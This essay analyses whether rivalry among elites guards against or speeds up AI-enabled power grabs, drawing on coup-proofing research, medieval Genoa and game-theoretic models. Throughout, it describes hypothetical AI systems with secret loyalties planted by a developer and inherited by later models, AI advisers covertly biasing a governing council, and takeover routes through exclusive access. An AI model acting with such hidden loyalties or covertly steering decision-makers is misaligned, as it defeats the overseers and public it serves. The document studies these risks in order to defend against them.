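# Does Elite Disunity Protect Against AI-Enabled Power Grabs or Accelerate Them?

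## The question and the concepts it needs

An AI-enabled power grab occurs when a person or group uses advanced AI to gain illegitimate control of a state or another major institution. It could be a coup with drones in place of soldiers. It could also take years and involve no violence, for example if a president fills the civil service with AI systems that follow only his orders.

Almost everyone would lose from an AI-enabled power grab, including most elites. Elites here are people or governments whose own decisions can change who governs or who controls advanced AI, such as a billionaire, a general or the head of an AI company. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists the self-interest of powerful people among its reasons for hope, since they "might otherwise lose out to their rivals". But they might not step in, partly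 because AI may advance too fast for them to follow and somebody seeking power may hide what is going on, as the profile notes. The same rivalry could also keep elites who understand the danger from stopping a power grab, if each waits for another to move first or decides that the safest course is to reach the top before anyone else does.

### How AI changes the seizure of power

Much of the later writing on the danger builds on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and name three risk factors.

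One is AI loyal to an institution's leader. An army or ministry that replaces its staff with AI has to decide whose orders the AI obeys, and its leader is well placed to decide this in his own favour. Davidson and his co-authors imagine military robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Such robots might carry out an illegal order.

Another is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. The chief executive of an AI company could order the AI systems that do the company's research to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on, until a system with that loyalty controls weapons.

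The last is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI systems far stronger than anyone else's. Its likelihood depends a good deal on whether there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves them. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that the same lead in months then becomes a much larger lead in ability. If ability, on some measure, doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead is about 19 per cent better than its nearest rival, but if ability doubles every month, that developer is eight times better. At some point this would become a decisive advantage, a lead so large that all rivals together could not stop its holder. They would also have little time to try. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine the twentieth century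 at ten times its real speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. An intelligence explosion may never happen, or, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, it may fizzle out quickly and let rivals catch up.

These factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to the best AI can plant a hidden loyalty that nobody else has the tools to find.

All this removes the need for helpers. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to produce something he can tax, and any of them can refuse, stall or reveal his plans. A coup may need only a few battalions, but it also needs the rest of the army not to intervene. Leaders still need helpers after they seize power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, note that heads of state have depended on a coalition of commanders, intelligence services and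 senior officials who could turn on them, and that company heads depend in a similar way on boards and executives. With loyal AI, a leader could do without much of that coalition. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the point to whole societies, arguing that states and economies have served human interests reliably only because they could not run without human participation, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less incentive to look after its citizens.

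AI systems that replace people might also refuse orders, and Anthropic has tried to make its AI model, Claude, willing to do so. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. In a passage quoted in the law-review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, it compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If this kind of training works, it restores some of the check that is lost when AI replaces people who could refuse. But the developer decides whether to do the training, and a developer or head of state who wanted obedient systems would have strong reason to leave it out.

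*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of notes that draws on ideas of the researcher Nora Ammann, sorts the existing limits on power into formal ones such as courts and elections, soft ones such as access to information, and checks on hard power. The hard-power checks exist because several actors have capital, armed force and the ability to earn money, so each has to reckon with the others. Strikers lose their leverage when machines can do their work, but a rival with her own data centres and AI does not lose hers in the same way, so other elites may be a main remaining check once machines have replaced the helpers. This check still depends on the others because, according to the notes, the loss of one check makes the rest easier to wear down. For example, a court can do little to protect a threatened billionaire if no armed body will enforce its rulings.

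### Who holds what in late 2026

The elites that matter most fall into three overlapping groups: owners, AI companies and states.

Owners hold the money and the hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The relevant AI companies are the frontier developers, which build models at or near the highest current level of ability. In June 2026, Cotra estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another. Google is both an owner and a frontier developer, while Anthropic and OpenAI need others to supply enormous amounts of computing power.

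States have armies, courts and the power to tax, and they are still far larger than any firm. 80,000 Hours reckons that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. A government can also see when a company is growing too strong, and has the means to stop it. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), puts the total chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a government could notice and stop the company. Those figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. They come from gut estimates and a simple model, so the ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages. Governments also may not use the means they have. On 29 September 2026 AI executives and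 President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on self-regulation. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

### One ruler or several

In a personal takeover, one person, or that person's close circle, ends up above all other elites. Forethought gives the fictional example of Dr Reeves, who runs a single national AI project, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty into the army's drones. In a joint takeover, several elites share control and exclude everyone else. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes one in which elections continue and voters get richer, while behind the scenes a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what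 the public hears.

Rule by a small committee can narrow towards rule by one person. In a scenario from the written profile, the American government fears that China will overtake it and puts all the country's AI development under a nine-seat council of officials and company executives. A company called Apex holds only three seats, but all the council's AI advisers run on Apex technology and covertly bias its decisions. Power gradually shifts to the executives of Apex and one partner firm, though the council formally remains in charge. An estimate like nonplus's, which uses a threshold of 25 people, covers both a lone ruler and a small committee. The difference may matter little to most of the population, but it decides whether many members of the elite have a share of power or none, so they can be expected to act with that in mind.

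Disunity also needs a more precise definition, because the word covers at least three conditions. Elites may have conflicting aims. They may have separate resources, so that each has money, computing power or armed force that the others cannot cut off. Or they may be unable to act together because they lack trust, a safe way to talk, or legal permission. Each condition can occur without the others. The members of the imaginary council surely disagreed about many things, but their disagreements protected nobody because they all depended on one supplier. Two developers may both want to slow down, as leading companies proposed in 2026, but have no agreement that either would rely on. Close allies may have separate resources, such as a private army each, without having conflicting aims.

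An invented example shows why the kind of takeover matters. Ada and Boris run the two strongest AI companies in a country. Together they could overpower the government, and either could do so alone with a long enough lead.

| | Joint takeover | Personal takeover |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada and Boris are partners** | 6 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| **Ada and Boris are rivals** | 1 in 100 | 7 in 100 |

As partners, Ada and Boris could easily plot together, but neither is in a hurry and each can see what the other is building. As rivals, they would never trust each other enough to share control of a country, but they race, skip precautions and keep secrets, and one of them may pull far ahead. The total risk is 8 in 100 in both rows, but rivalry makes a joint takeover much less likely and a personal one much more likely. This assumes that a race can produce a long lead. If Ada and Boris always stay level,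 each can block the other, and the risk of a personal takeover under rivalry might fall from 7 in 100 to below 2 in 100.

### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for several ways people fail to get what they all want.

In a coordination problem, each party would act if the others did, but none wants to act alone. Ten tenants with a bad landlord can face one. If enough of them withhold the rent, he gives everyone who joined a reduction worth $1,000. If too few do, he evicts those who tried, which costs each of them $4,000. A tenant who thinks enough others will join with probability *p* expects to gain 1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. All ten may hate the landlord and still pay because each is only 70 per cent sure that enough others will join. Elites who face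 a would-be ruler can be in the same position. Traditionally, the plotters can be too, which is why political scientists model coups as coordination games. A LessWrong post by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, observes that loyal AI lets a plotter bypass the problem. People who want to resist him would still have to coordinate.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape, because each party gains by breaking a deal that all would prefer to see kept. Suppose two bakers on one street agree to close on Sundays. Both like the day off, but each would do better still by opening while the other is closed, and neither wants to be closed while the other is open. So both open, and both lose their Sunday off. Reassurance would help the tenants, since a tenant who is certain of the others will join them, but a baker who is certain that the other will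 close has even more reason to open. The bakers need some way to detect and punish cheating.

A commitment problem arises when a party cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once its power has grown. Suppose a woman pays for her husband's medical training in return for his promise to support her afterwards. Once he has the degree, only his goodwill would make him keep the promise. An ally who helps a would-be ruler takes a similar risk. AI increases that risk because, as Forethought warns, the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. An ally who foresees this has good reason to refuse at the start, but also a reason to try to become the ruler himself.

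### Rivalry as a check and as an accelerant

On the protective view, rivalry keeps any one actor from getting away with a power grab. Forethought argues that leaders who do not yet know which of them will be able to seize power all have an interest in making it hard, and that if they agree on this early enough they "can keep each other in check". Several AI projects of similar strength can also inspect one another's systems, and if an army buys from several of them, a hidden loyalty in one project's systems does not compromise the whole force. A single national project would remove both safeguards. The EuroSafeAI post applies James Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition, suggesting AI models with different allegiances that check each other. Rivalry may also guard against joint domination. The technology writer Cory Doctorow, in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their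 products* (2026), thinks the American AI giants would love to stop battling each other and be protected from China, and the headline gives competition as their real fear. If he is right, the public should worry if these companies stop competing.

The view that disunity accelerates power grabs starts from what rivals do to keep up. Cotra warns that a tighter race leaves companies less slack for keeping AI under control. Armies that fear one another may rush to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has settled whose orders the weapons follow, and a foreign threat gives a head of state his best excuse for demanding that they follow his. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist replacing people with AI to lose their places to those who do not, so competition removes the human helpers even if no one is plotting to remove them. Rivalry between states can also produce dangerous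 unity at home. The two largest routes in the forecast by nonplus are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company.

Forethought and Cotra each see merit in both views. Forethought opposes a single national project unless other risks make one necessary, but grants that it could make the race less intense, free up money for safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the models. Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched so that none of them can overpower the state, but gives the harm to safety as a reason for doubt. She is more interested in two other rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that a leader could not keep its best AI to itself. The second would require them to train models to obey the law over the company, with an outside body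 checking that they had.

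## Separate forces as a barrier to coups

Rulers divided their armed forces to guard against coups long before anyone suggested dividing AI systems for the same purpose. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a 2020 Hamilton College interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin describes it as splitting the state's armed power among competing organisations. A ruler might add a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia to the regular army. These forces report to him separately from the generals, and he keeps them near the palace and other places that plotters would need to capture.

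### How a second force gets in the way

Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied 387 coup attempts and found that capturing the leader significantly raised the chance of success. A general who wants to overthrow a president also has to keep anyone else with guns from reversing the result. If the army is the only armed force, his troops can take the palace, and then he only needs his fellow officers, many of whom he has known for years, not to intervene. If there is also a palace guard, he must defeat it, win it over or get past it, and if he sounds out its commander beforehand, the commander may report him. A militarised police force in the capital poses the same problem.

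Each additional force can sharply reduce the general's chance of success. In an invented example, he has a 60 per cent chance of neutralising each force, and any force he fails to neutralise can stop him. His chance of success is then 60 per cent against the army alone, 36 per cent against the army and the guard, and about 22 per cent against all three. These figures assume that the forces are independent. If one forged order would neutralise all three, his chance is still 60 per cent.

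Researchers disagree about why separate forces make coups harder. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, treats a coup as a coordination game among soldiers who want above all to end up on the winning side. Suppose a captain wakes to a radio announcement that the army has taken power. He likes the president, but if he thinks the other battalions have accepted the coup, he will expect resistance to get his men killed for nothing. If every captain reasons this way, nobody resists and the coup succeeds. High-ranking plotters succeed more often, which Singh attributes to their greater ability to shape what other soldiers expect. Generals can shape these expectations in meetings that look routine, while junior officers usually have to seize a broadcasting station and bluff. A review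 in Australian Outlook objects that high-ranking plotters may succeed more often simply because they have more troops and weapons.

If coups work as Singh thinks, separate forces should help mainly by making it harder for plotters to coordinate, since commanders of different organisations rarely meet and attract suspicion when they do. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, conducted case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found more support for another explanation. A rival force such as the palace guard has a reason to fight even for a president it dislikes, because its members expect a successful junta to disband them or put them under the army. The plotters may promise otherwise, but nothing would hold them to the promise once they were in power.

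A plotter with loyal robots could skip much of the coordination that Singh describes, but a rival force with its own reasons to fight would still be an obstacle. If that force were a palace guard made up of robots, however, its members would have no jobs to lose, and they would resist only if their commander ordered it or their developer had trained them to.

### Fewer successes, more attempts

For her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin built a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) explains that she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and the memoirs of coup participants, to record who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed. She also included rulers who counterbalanced and lost power. Many earlier studies had looked only at those who stayed in power, so they could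 not show whether counterbalancing was the reason.

In Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela’s military to remove its president* (2019), De Bruin reports that a coup is almost twice as likely to fail when the ruler has at least three security forces as when armed power is less divided. Regimes that counterbalance by dividing their forces may differ from the rest in other ways, though she found that military strength was only weakly correlated with either counterbalancing or coup success.

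However, De Bruin found that counterbalancing did not deter coup attempts. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, perhaps because officers resent a competitor for money and recruits. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her book, the increase came from new militias and intelligence services. New presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin acknowledges that the causation could run the other way, because a ruler who senses a plot has good reason to create a new force.

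Whether a ruler is safer overall depends on how often coups are attempted and how often they succeed. Suppose that 40 of every 100 coups fail against a unified army and 78 fail against divided forces. The share that succeed drops from 60 to 22 per cent, so attempts would have to become about 2.7 times as frequent before the ruler was worse off. The base rates are invented, but resentment alone seems unlikely to cause a rise that large. The country may still be worse off. De Bruin finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, and compares the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the one of 1965, which became a war.

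Evidence from other studies is more mixed. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, finds that counterbalancing deters attempts. But Jin, in *Coup-proofing*, points out that this result depends on the measure used. The presence of paramilitary forces made a difference, while the number of effective ground combat organisations did not. Jin also cites work by Böhmelt and Pilster finding that the risk of a coup rises again once a country has more than two equally strong military organisations. Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, says his own research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. The claim that separate forces make coups fail seems better supported than any claim about how they affect the number of attempts.

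All this research concerns soldiers who try to remove a ruler. De Bruin's book does not cover self-coups, in which someone already in office seizes more power than the law allows. This is a large gap because a head of state with loyal AI is one of the most likely people to carry out a personal takeover. Counterbalancing may even help him, since the extra forces answer to him. In 2017 President Maduro of Venezuela created a special police unit, the FAES, officially to fight crime. He came to rely on it to suppress protests, and the human rights group Provea linked it to over 200 deaths in 2018. Division can also hurt a ruler, as it did in Tunisia. Rivalry with the police had alienated the army from President Ben Ali, and during the uprising of 2010–11 its officers would not use force against civilians to save him. But a force that answers to someone else would be a more dependable check on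 a head of state.

### Genoa and the podestà

Several armed groups with no authority above them can also keep one another in check, though they may have to give up a great deal to do so. Medieval Genoa is a well-documented case, which the economic historian Avner Greif analyses in *Building a State*, a chapter of his book *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy*.

Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. It depended on the ships and soldiers of two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos. Together the clans could raid ships or win trading privileges in foreign ports, and the privileges were more lucrative. In Greif's model the clans share the income from piracy and privileges, each spends some of its share on military strength, and each can attack the other. The winner of a war keeps all future income from the privileges, but joint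 piracy ends.

A simplified version shows why peace was expensive. Let *R* be the value of the city's privileges and *P* the value of joint piracy, with both split equally in peacetime. Let *c* be the cost of a war to the attacker and *p* the attacker's chance of winning. Peace is worth ½*R* + ½*P* to each clan and an attack is worth *pR* − *c*, so an attack pays if

*p* > ½ + (*c* + ½*P*) / *R*.

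If *c* is 5, *P* is 10 and *R* is 50, a clan attacks only if its chance of victory is above 70 per cent. If trade grows until *R* is 200, that threshold falls to 55 per cent. Each clan then has to spend more on arms to keep the other's chances below it. At some point a new privilege costs a clan more in arms than it brings in, so the clan prefers to forgo profitable trade.

Genoa's history fits this quite well. Its clans fought no war with each other from 1099 to 1154, but by 1143 they were already building fortified enclaves with towers. Pisa, where a single clan held most of the known leadership posts, had at most 60 per cent of Genoa's population, yet it won privileges from Byzantium to Spain while Genoa had only a handful. In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps to reimpose his rule on the Italian cities. This threat made control of Genoa less attractive, so the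 clans could safely cooperate, and they soon won privileges all around the Mediterranean. The threat receded in 1164. By then control of Genoa was worth much more, and the clans went to war that same year.

Peace returned in 1194, when another emperor demanded Genoa's help in attacking Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute under the old system, and the city accepted a podestà, an outsider who served as its military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year. Some historians regard him as little more than a hired administrator, while others credit his soldiers with keeping the peace. Greif finds both explanations incomplete. The benefits of cooperation had not held the clans together under the consuls, so good administration alone should not have done so either. The second explanation leaves unclear why a podestà who could defeat the clans never made himself dictator.

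Greif argues that the podestà was weak, but strong enough to decide a fight between two clans. Suppose each clan has a strength of 10 and the podestà has 4. He cannot conquer the city, and he gains little by helping one clan crush the other, because the victor could refuse to reward him and he could not force it to. But if the Carmadinos attack, the podestà and the Manecianos have a combined strength of 14 against 10. He fights only if the clan under attack also fights, which gives that clan a reason to fight back. Each clan therefore refrains from attacking because it does not expect to gain by it.

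The Genoese took care to keep him neutral. A council with members from every part of the city chose him, so that no clan could control the choice. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property, trade or even socialise in Genoa. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. He then had to leave and stay away for several years. The city also paid him well, and a good reputation could win him a post elsewhere.

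The system lasted about 150 years. Long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, up from 3 per cent in the previous three decades. Evidence from one city cannot prove that the podestà caused this faster growth, but the timing and the contrast with the civil wars make Greif's account plausible.

The arrangement worked only while the clans were roughly equal. If one clan grows from 10 to 15, the podestà and the other clan have only 14 between them. The system did not discourage the clans from arming, recruiting clients and teaching their children to take revenge, and they did all three. After 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace, and Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars in the next two centuries.

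### Several AI systems in place of one

Forethought suggests that an army should buy AI from several projects, which applies counterbalancing to suppliers. Suppose each supplier's system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If a country's army, police and palace guard all use one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that a plotter secretly controls all three. If each force uses a different, independent supplier, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 27 per cent. As in De Bruin's findings on coups, plotters have more places to start but are much less likely to succeed.

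Her findings on new forces may also apply to AI companies. A company that learns the government is about to fund a competitor might act while it still can, like an officer corps faced with a new militia. This is speculation, but it is a reason to bring in several suppliers early, before any of them could do much harm.

Having several suppliers to the army does little to restrain a president who commands it. In her interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have frontier AI too, so that access is not limited to the executive. A court could then examine the software in military drones with tools as good as those of the ministry that bought the drones. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further, proposing public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens do not have to rely entirely on company systems. Such access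 helps people discover a plot, but courts have no troops, so someone with armed force still has to act on what a court finds.

Hadshar also warns that a narrow safeguard can move the danger from one actor to another. For example, strict audits for secret loyalties might stop the head of an AI company from seizing power without stopping a president who openly controls military AI.

Hadshar and MacAskill also worry about concentration at the international level. Hadshar is sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and of international bodies that would bring all development into one institution. Both are more enthusiastic about a body like Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran a shared network of communications satellites from the 1960s. It would govern AI development but contract the work out to several competing frontier developers. Such a body could act rather like a podestà.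 If it had no models of its own, it could not easily dominate the developers, but if one of them turned aggressive, it could move money and computing power to the others. It would also share the podestà's weakness, because a developer with a decisive advantage could defeat the body and all the other developers combined. And if its officials could give orders to every system it paid for, they would have the concentrated power that the competing contracts were meant to prevent.

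*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, argues more broadly for many centres of AI power. It argues that a single all-powerful project would be a single point of failure and would attract ruthless people, because everything would depend on who ran it. Rival powers might also attack the project if they expected it to take over the world. The post compares a safer arrangement to seL4, the core of a secure operating system, which gives each component access only to what it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one component does not gain access to the rest.

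The post concedes that a world with many centres of power would face a constant risk of takeover attempts, and that many more people could get hold of AI-designed biological weapons and cyberweapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise does not treat either concentrated or widespread access as automatically safe. Much depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. If someone tries to take over with hacked drones and fails within a day, a few extra attempts may be worth accepting to make success much less likely. But if the loser can release an engineered virus, one failed attempt could be worse than many successful coups.

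A more basic objection to relying on separate forces is that if they all run on the same AI model, whoever secretly controls the model controls all of them, however much their commanders hate each other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure at one supplier could hit many organisations at once. Even with three suppliers on the market, bodies that are supposed to check each other could end up using the same one. If an army, a police force and a court each picked one of the three at random, there would be only a 22 per cent chance that they all picked different suppliers.

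*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which dividing power over computing helps only if no single coalition can block every recovery path, meaning every way of restoring lawful control. This is a hitting-set problem, in which one looks for the smallest group of actors with a role in every path. For example, suppose the police can enforce a court order with the help of model A, the army can refuse illegal orders with model B, and the legislature can trace and cut off a plotter's money with model C. Even if three different companies make the models, one cloud company can block every path by itself if all three models run in its data centres.

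## How rivals can join against a would-be ruler

Separate armies and AI suppliers protect a country only if the people who control them use them against a would-be ruler. Suppose the head of a leading AI company starts to build a private drone force. His rivals could cut off his chips, freeze his money or call in the army, but to stop him they have to complete four steps. They have to notice the drones. They have to agree that he is preparing a power grab and not, say, fulfilling a defence contract. Each has to expect enough of the others to act, because a bank that freezes his accounts on its own may only make an enemy of him. And they have to act before he is too strong to stop. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed about 41 per cent of the time.

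### A limit that everyone can see

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) deals with the middle two steps, which are agreeing that a ruler has gone too far and expecting others to act. In its model, a ruler faces two groups and falls only if both resist him, so he can safely wrong one as long as the other stands aside.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to this model for a laboratory experiment. Each group normally gets 8. If the ruler wrongs group A, A loses 6. Half of that is wasted, and the ruler gives 1 of the remaining 3 to group B to keep its support. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds.

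| The ruler wrongs A | B stands aside | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits** | A gets 2, B gets 9 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A resists** | A gets 1, B gets 9 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

B does better by standing aside whatever A does. A can work this out, so it submits and keeps 2 rather than resisting alone and keeping 1. The bribe makes things worse, but B would have reason to stand aside even without it, because rescuing A would leave B worse off by 1. The ruler takes a bigger risk if he wrongs both groups at once, because each group then gets 2 if both submit and 7 if both resist, which gives them a shared reason to fight.

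B's calculation changes if the game continues, because B may be the next victim. Suppose the groups have an understanding that both will resist any wrong to either. If one of them ever stands aside, the understanding ends and the ruler exploits both from then on. By standing aside B gains 2 today, since it gets 9 instead of 7, but in every later round it gets 2 instead of 8. Let δ be the value B puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Standing aside is then worthwhile only if

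2 > 6δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ has to be below ¼. A group that cares about the next round even a third as much as this one will resist. A ruler who expects this leaves both groups alone, so nobody has to fight. Weingast calls such a limit self-enforcing, because the ruler respects it out of self-interest.

The understanding works only if both groups agree on what counts as a wrong. If A thinks the king may not dismiss judges and B thinks he may, A will resist alone when he dismisses one, and lose. Weingast's remedy is a limit that both groups accept in advance, such as a constitution or a pact. It has to be public, since A needs to know the limit, to know that B knows it, and to know that B expects A to act on it. Where the limit is set matters less than whether both groups would recognise a breach.

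Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An official ordered to jail journalists may refuse if she expects her colleagues to refuse too. A well-known human rights law gives her a reason to expect this, because everyone in the ministry knows which orders it forbids. Simply publicising such laws may therefore increase compliance with them. If AI replaces the officials, this effect disappears inside the ministry, but a well-known rule could still help people outside it. For example, generals, judges and rival companies would all recognise a breach of a law that plainly forbids putting any military AI under one person's control.

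Weingast applies his model to England in 1688–89. The two main parties, the Whigs and the Tories, disagreed about what a king was allowed to do. In the early 1680s Charles II moved against the Whigs, who had tried to keep his Catholic brother James from inheriting the throne, and the Tories supported him. James II, who became king in 1685, soon turned on the Tories too, for example by giving Catholics offices that the law reserved for Anglicans. Leading men from both parties then invited the Dutch prince William of Orange to intervene, and James fled. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a monarch must not do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. On Weingast's reading, the parties now agreed on what counted as a wrong, so both knew when to act.

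Others doubt that agreement among elites explains so much. Greif and Rubin point out that Parliament had no army during the revolution and could not credibly threaten to create one; the army that faced James was William's. Narizny (2019), in *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government*, denies that the settlement was a clever solution to a coordination problem. He credits the rise of landowners who lived on commercial farming and did not need royal favours, and tests this by looking at who sided with the King and who with Parliament at the start of the Civil War in the 1640s. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, is closer to Weingast. Using data on 750 members of the Restoration Parliament, he argues that the main achievement of the revolution and its aftermath was a solid coalition of elites with fairly settled views on the issues that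 had divided them.

These accounts are easier to combine than the papers suggest. People can use a public limit on the ruler's power to judge when to resist, but they also need the means to resist and an income that the ruler cannot take away. By that standard, an AI company that depends on government contracts for its income looks more like a courtier than like one of Narizny's landowners, and a president could expect it not to resist.

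### Resistance in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had students play the game for money, and those in the American sessions typically earned $25 to $40 each. One student played the ruler and two played his subjects. When rulers tried to exploit both subjects in the first ten rounds, the subjects successfully resisted together 69 per cent of the time, and rulers soon learned to exploit only one.

Repeating the game helped less than Weingast's argument would suggest. Rulers still exploited one subject in at least half of the rounds, partly because a ruler can also react to earlier rounds. If B helps A, the ruler can make B the next victim, and A may not help B in return. Of the eight-round games in which exploitation became the norm, nine began with the favoured subject resisting alone. In eight of those nine, the ruler turned on that subject next.

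Two changes to the game made resistance more common. When the experimenters reshuffled the subjects' labels after each round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, favoured subjects resisted significantly more often. When the subjects could privately message each other about whether they intended to resist, exploitation fell substantially, even though the messages were not binding. The favoured subject's message mattered most, because the victim was already willing to resist if they expected help. In an earlier experiment without repetition, Cason and Mui found that messages raised the share of cases in which the ruler exploited neither subject from 7 per cent to between 25 and 37 per cent.

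Students risking a few dollars may behave very differently from billionaires risking everything, but the results may at least carry over from individuals to organisations. When Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group, the rates of resistance and exploitation did not change, and communication could again deter the ruler. If the same holds for AI companies and ministries, private talks between them could do much to deter a would-be ruler. But if he used AI to read his rivals' messages, he would learn of the talks and know whom to punish first, removing both of the advantages that helped the students.

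### Allies who have to guess

Unlike the subjects in these games, a dictator's allies often cannot see what he has done, although they are the people most likely to remove him. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Milan Svolik, 2009) examines authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders such as ministers and army officers removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16. These figures cover only leaders who fell, so they do not show how often insiders tried and failed or were too afraid to try.

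Svolik's model explains why they might be afraid. In it, a dictator shares power with a group of allies who can punish him only by rebelling. He can gain power at their expense, for example by quietly promoting officers who are loyal to him alone. The allies see only unreliable signs of this, and a rebellion may fail. If they rebelled at every sign, they would often risk their lives over nothing, so they let some signs pass. Each time the dictator gains power unopposed, a future rebellion becomes less likely to succeed.

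As an invented example, suppose the allies think there is a 20 per cent chance that the dictator is secretly building up his power this year. Unusual transfers of officers happen in 60 per cent of years when he is doing so and in 15 per cent of years when he is not. If the allies see such transfers, their estimate rises to 50 per cent. An ally's position is worth 10 if the dictator is still sharing power, 4 if he is not, 9 after a successful rebellion and 0 after a failed one.

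If the allies think there is a 50 per cent chance that the dictator has betrayed them, waiting is worth 7 on average. A rebellion with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth 7.2, so they rebel. If the dictator has already grown strong enough to cut that chance to 60 per cent, a rebellion is worth only 5.4, and the allies wait, even though their evidence is the same. They would now have to be about 77 per cent sure of the betrayal before they rebelled. Once the chance of success falls to 40 per cent, a rebellion is worth 3.6, which is less than the 4 they get from a dictator they know has betrayed them, so they submit whatever they find out.

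Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy if the dictator's allies can still threaten the dictator, and an established autocracy if they no longer can. Most dictators fall before their rule becomes established, but those who last that long may rule for decades, which would explain why so many reigns are short and a few are very long. In a later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he argues that councils and parties that meet regularly can help allies see whether the dictator is keeping to the bargain. This also protects the dictator from a rebellion based on a false suspicion.

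AI could make the allies' position worse in two ways. A software update that makes an AI system secretly loyal to the leader leaves fewer signs than a reshuffle of generals, and a leader whose AI improves quickly may pass from a contested to an established position before anyone is sure what they have seen. Regular disclosure of how a company uses its computing power might give allies some of the information that Svolik's councils provide.

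### Why three weak players can hold together

Even rivals who know what is happening may fear one another, because if they defeat the would-be ruler together, one of them could turn on the rest. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) models which groups can survive when nobody can make a binding promise. Each player has a certain amount of power, and a group with more than half the total power of those still in the game can expel everyone else. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each prefers a small group, provided they won't be expelled next.

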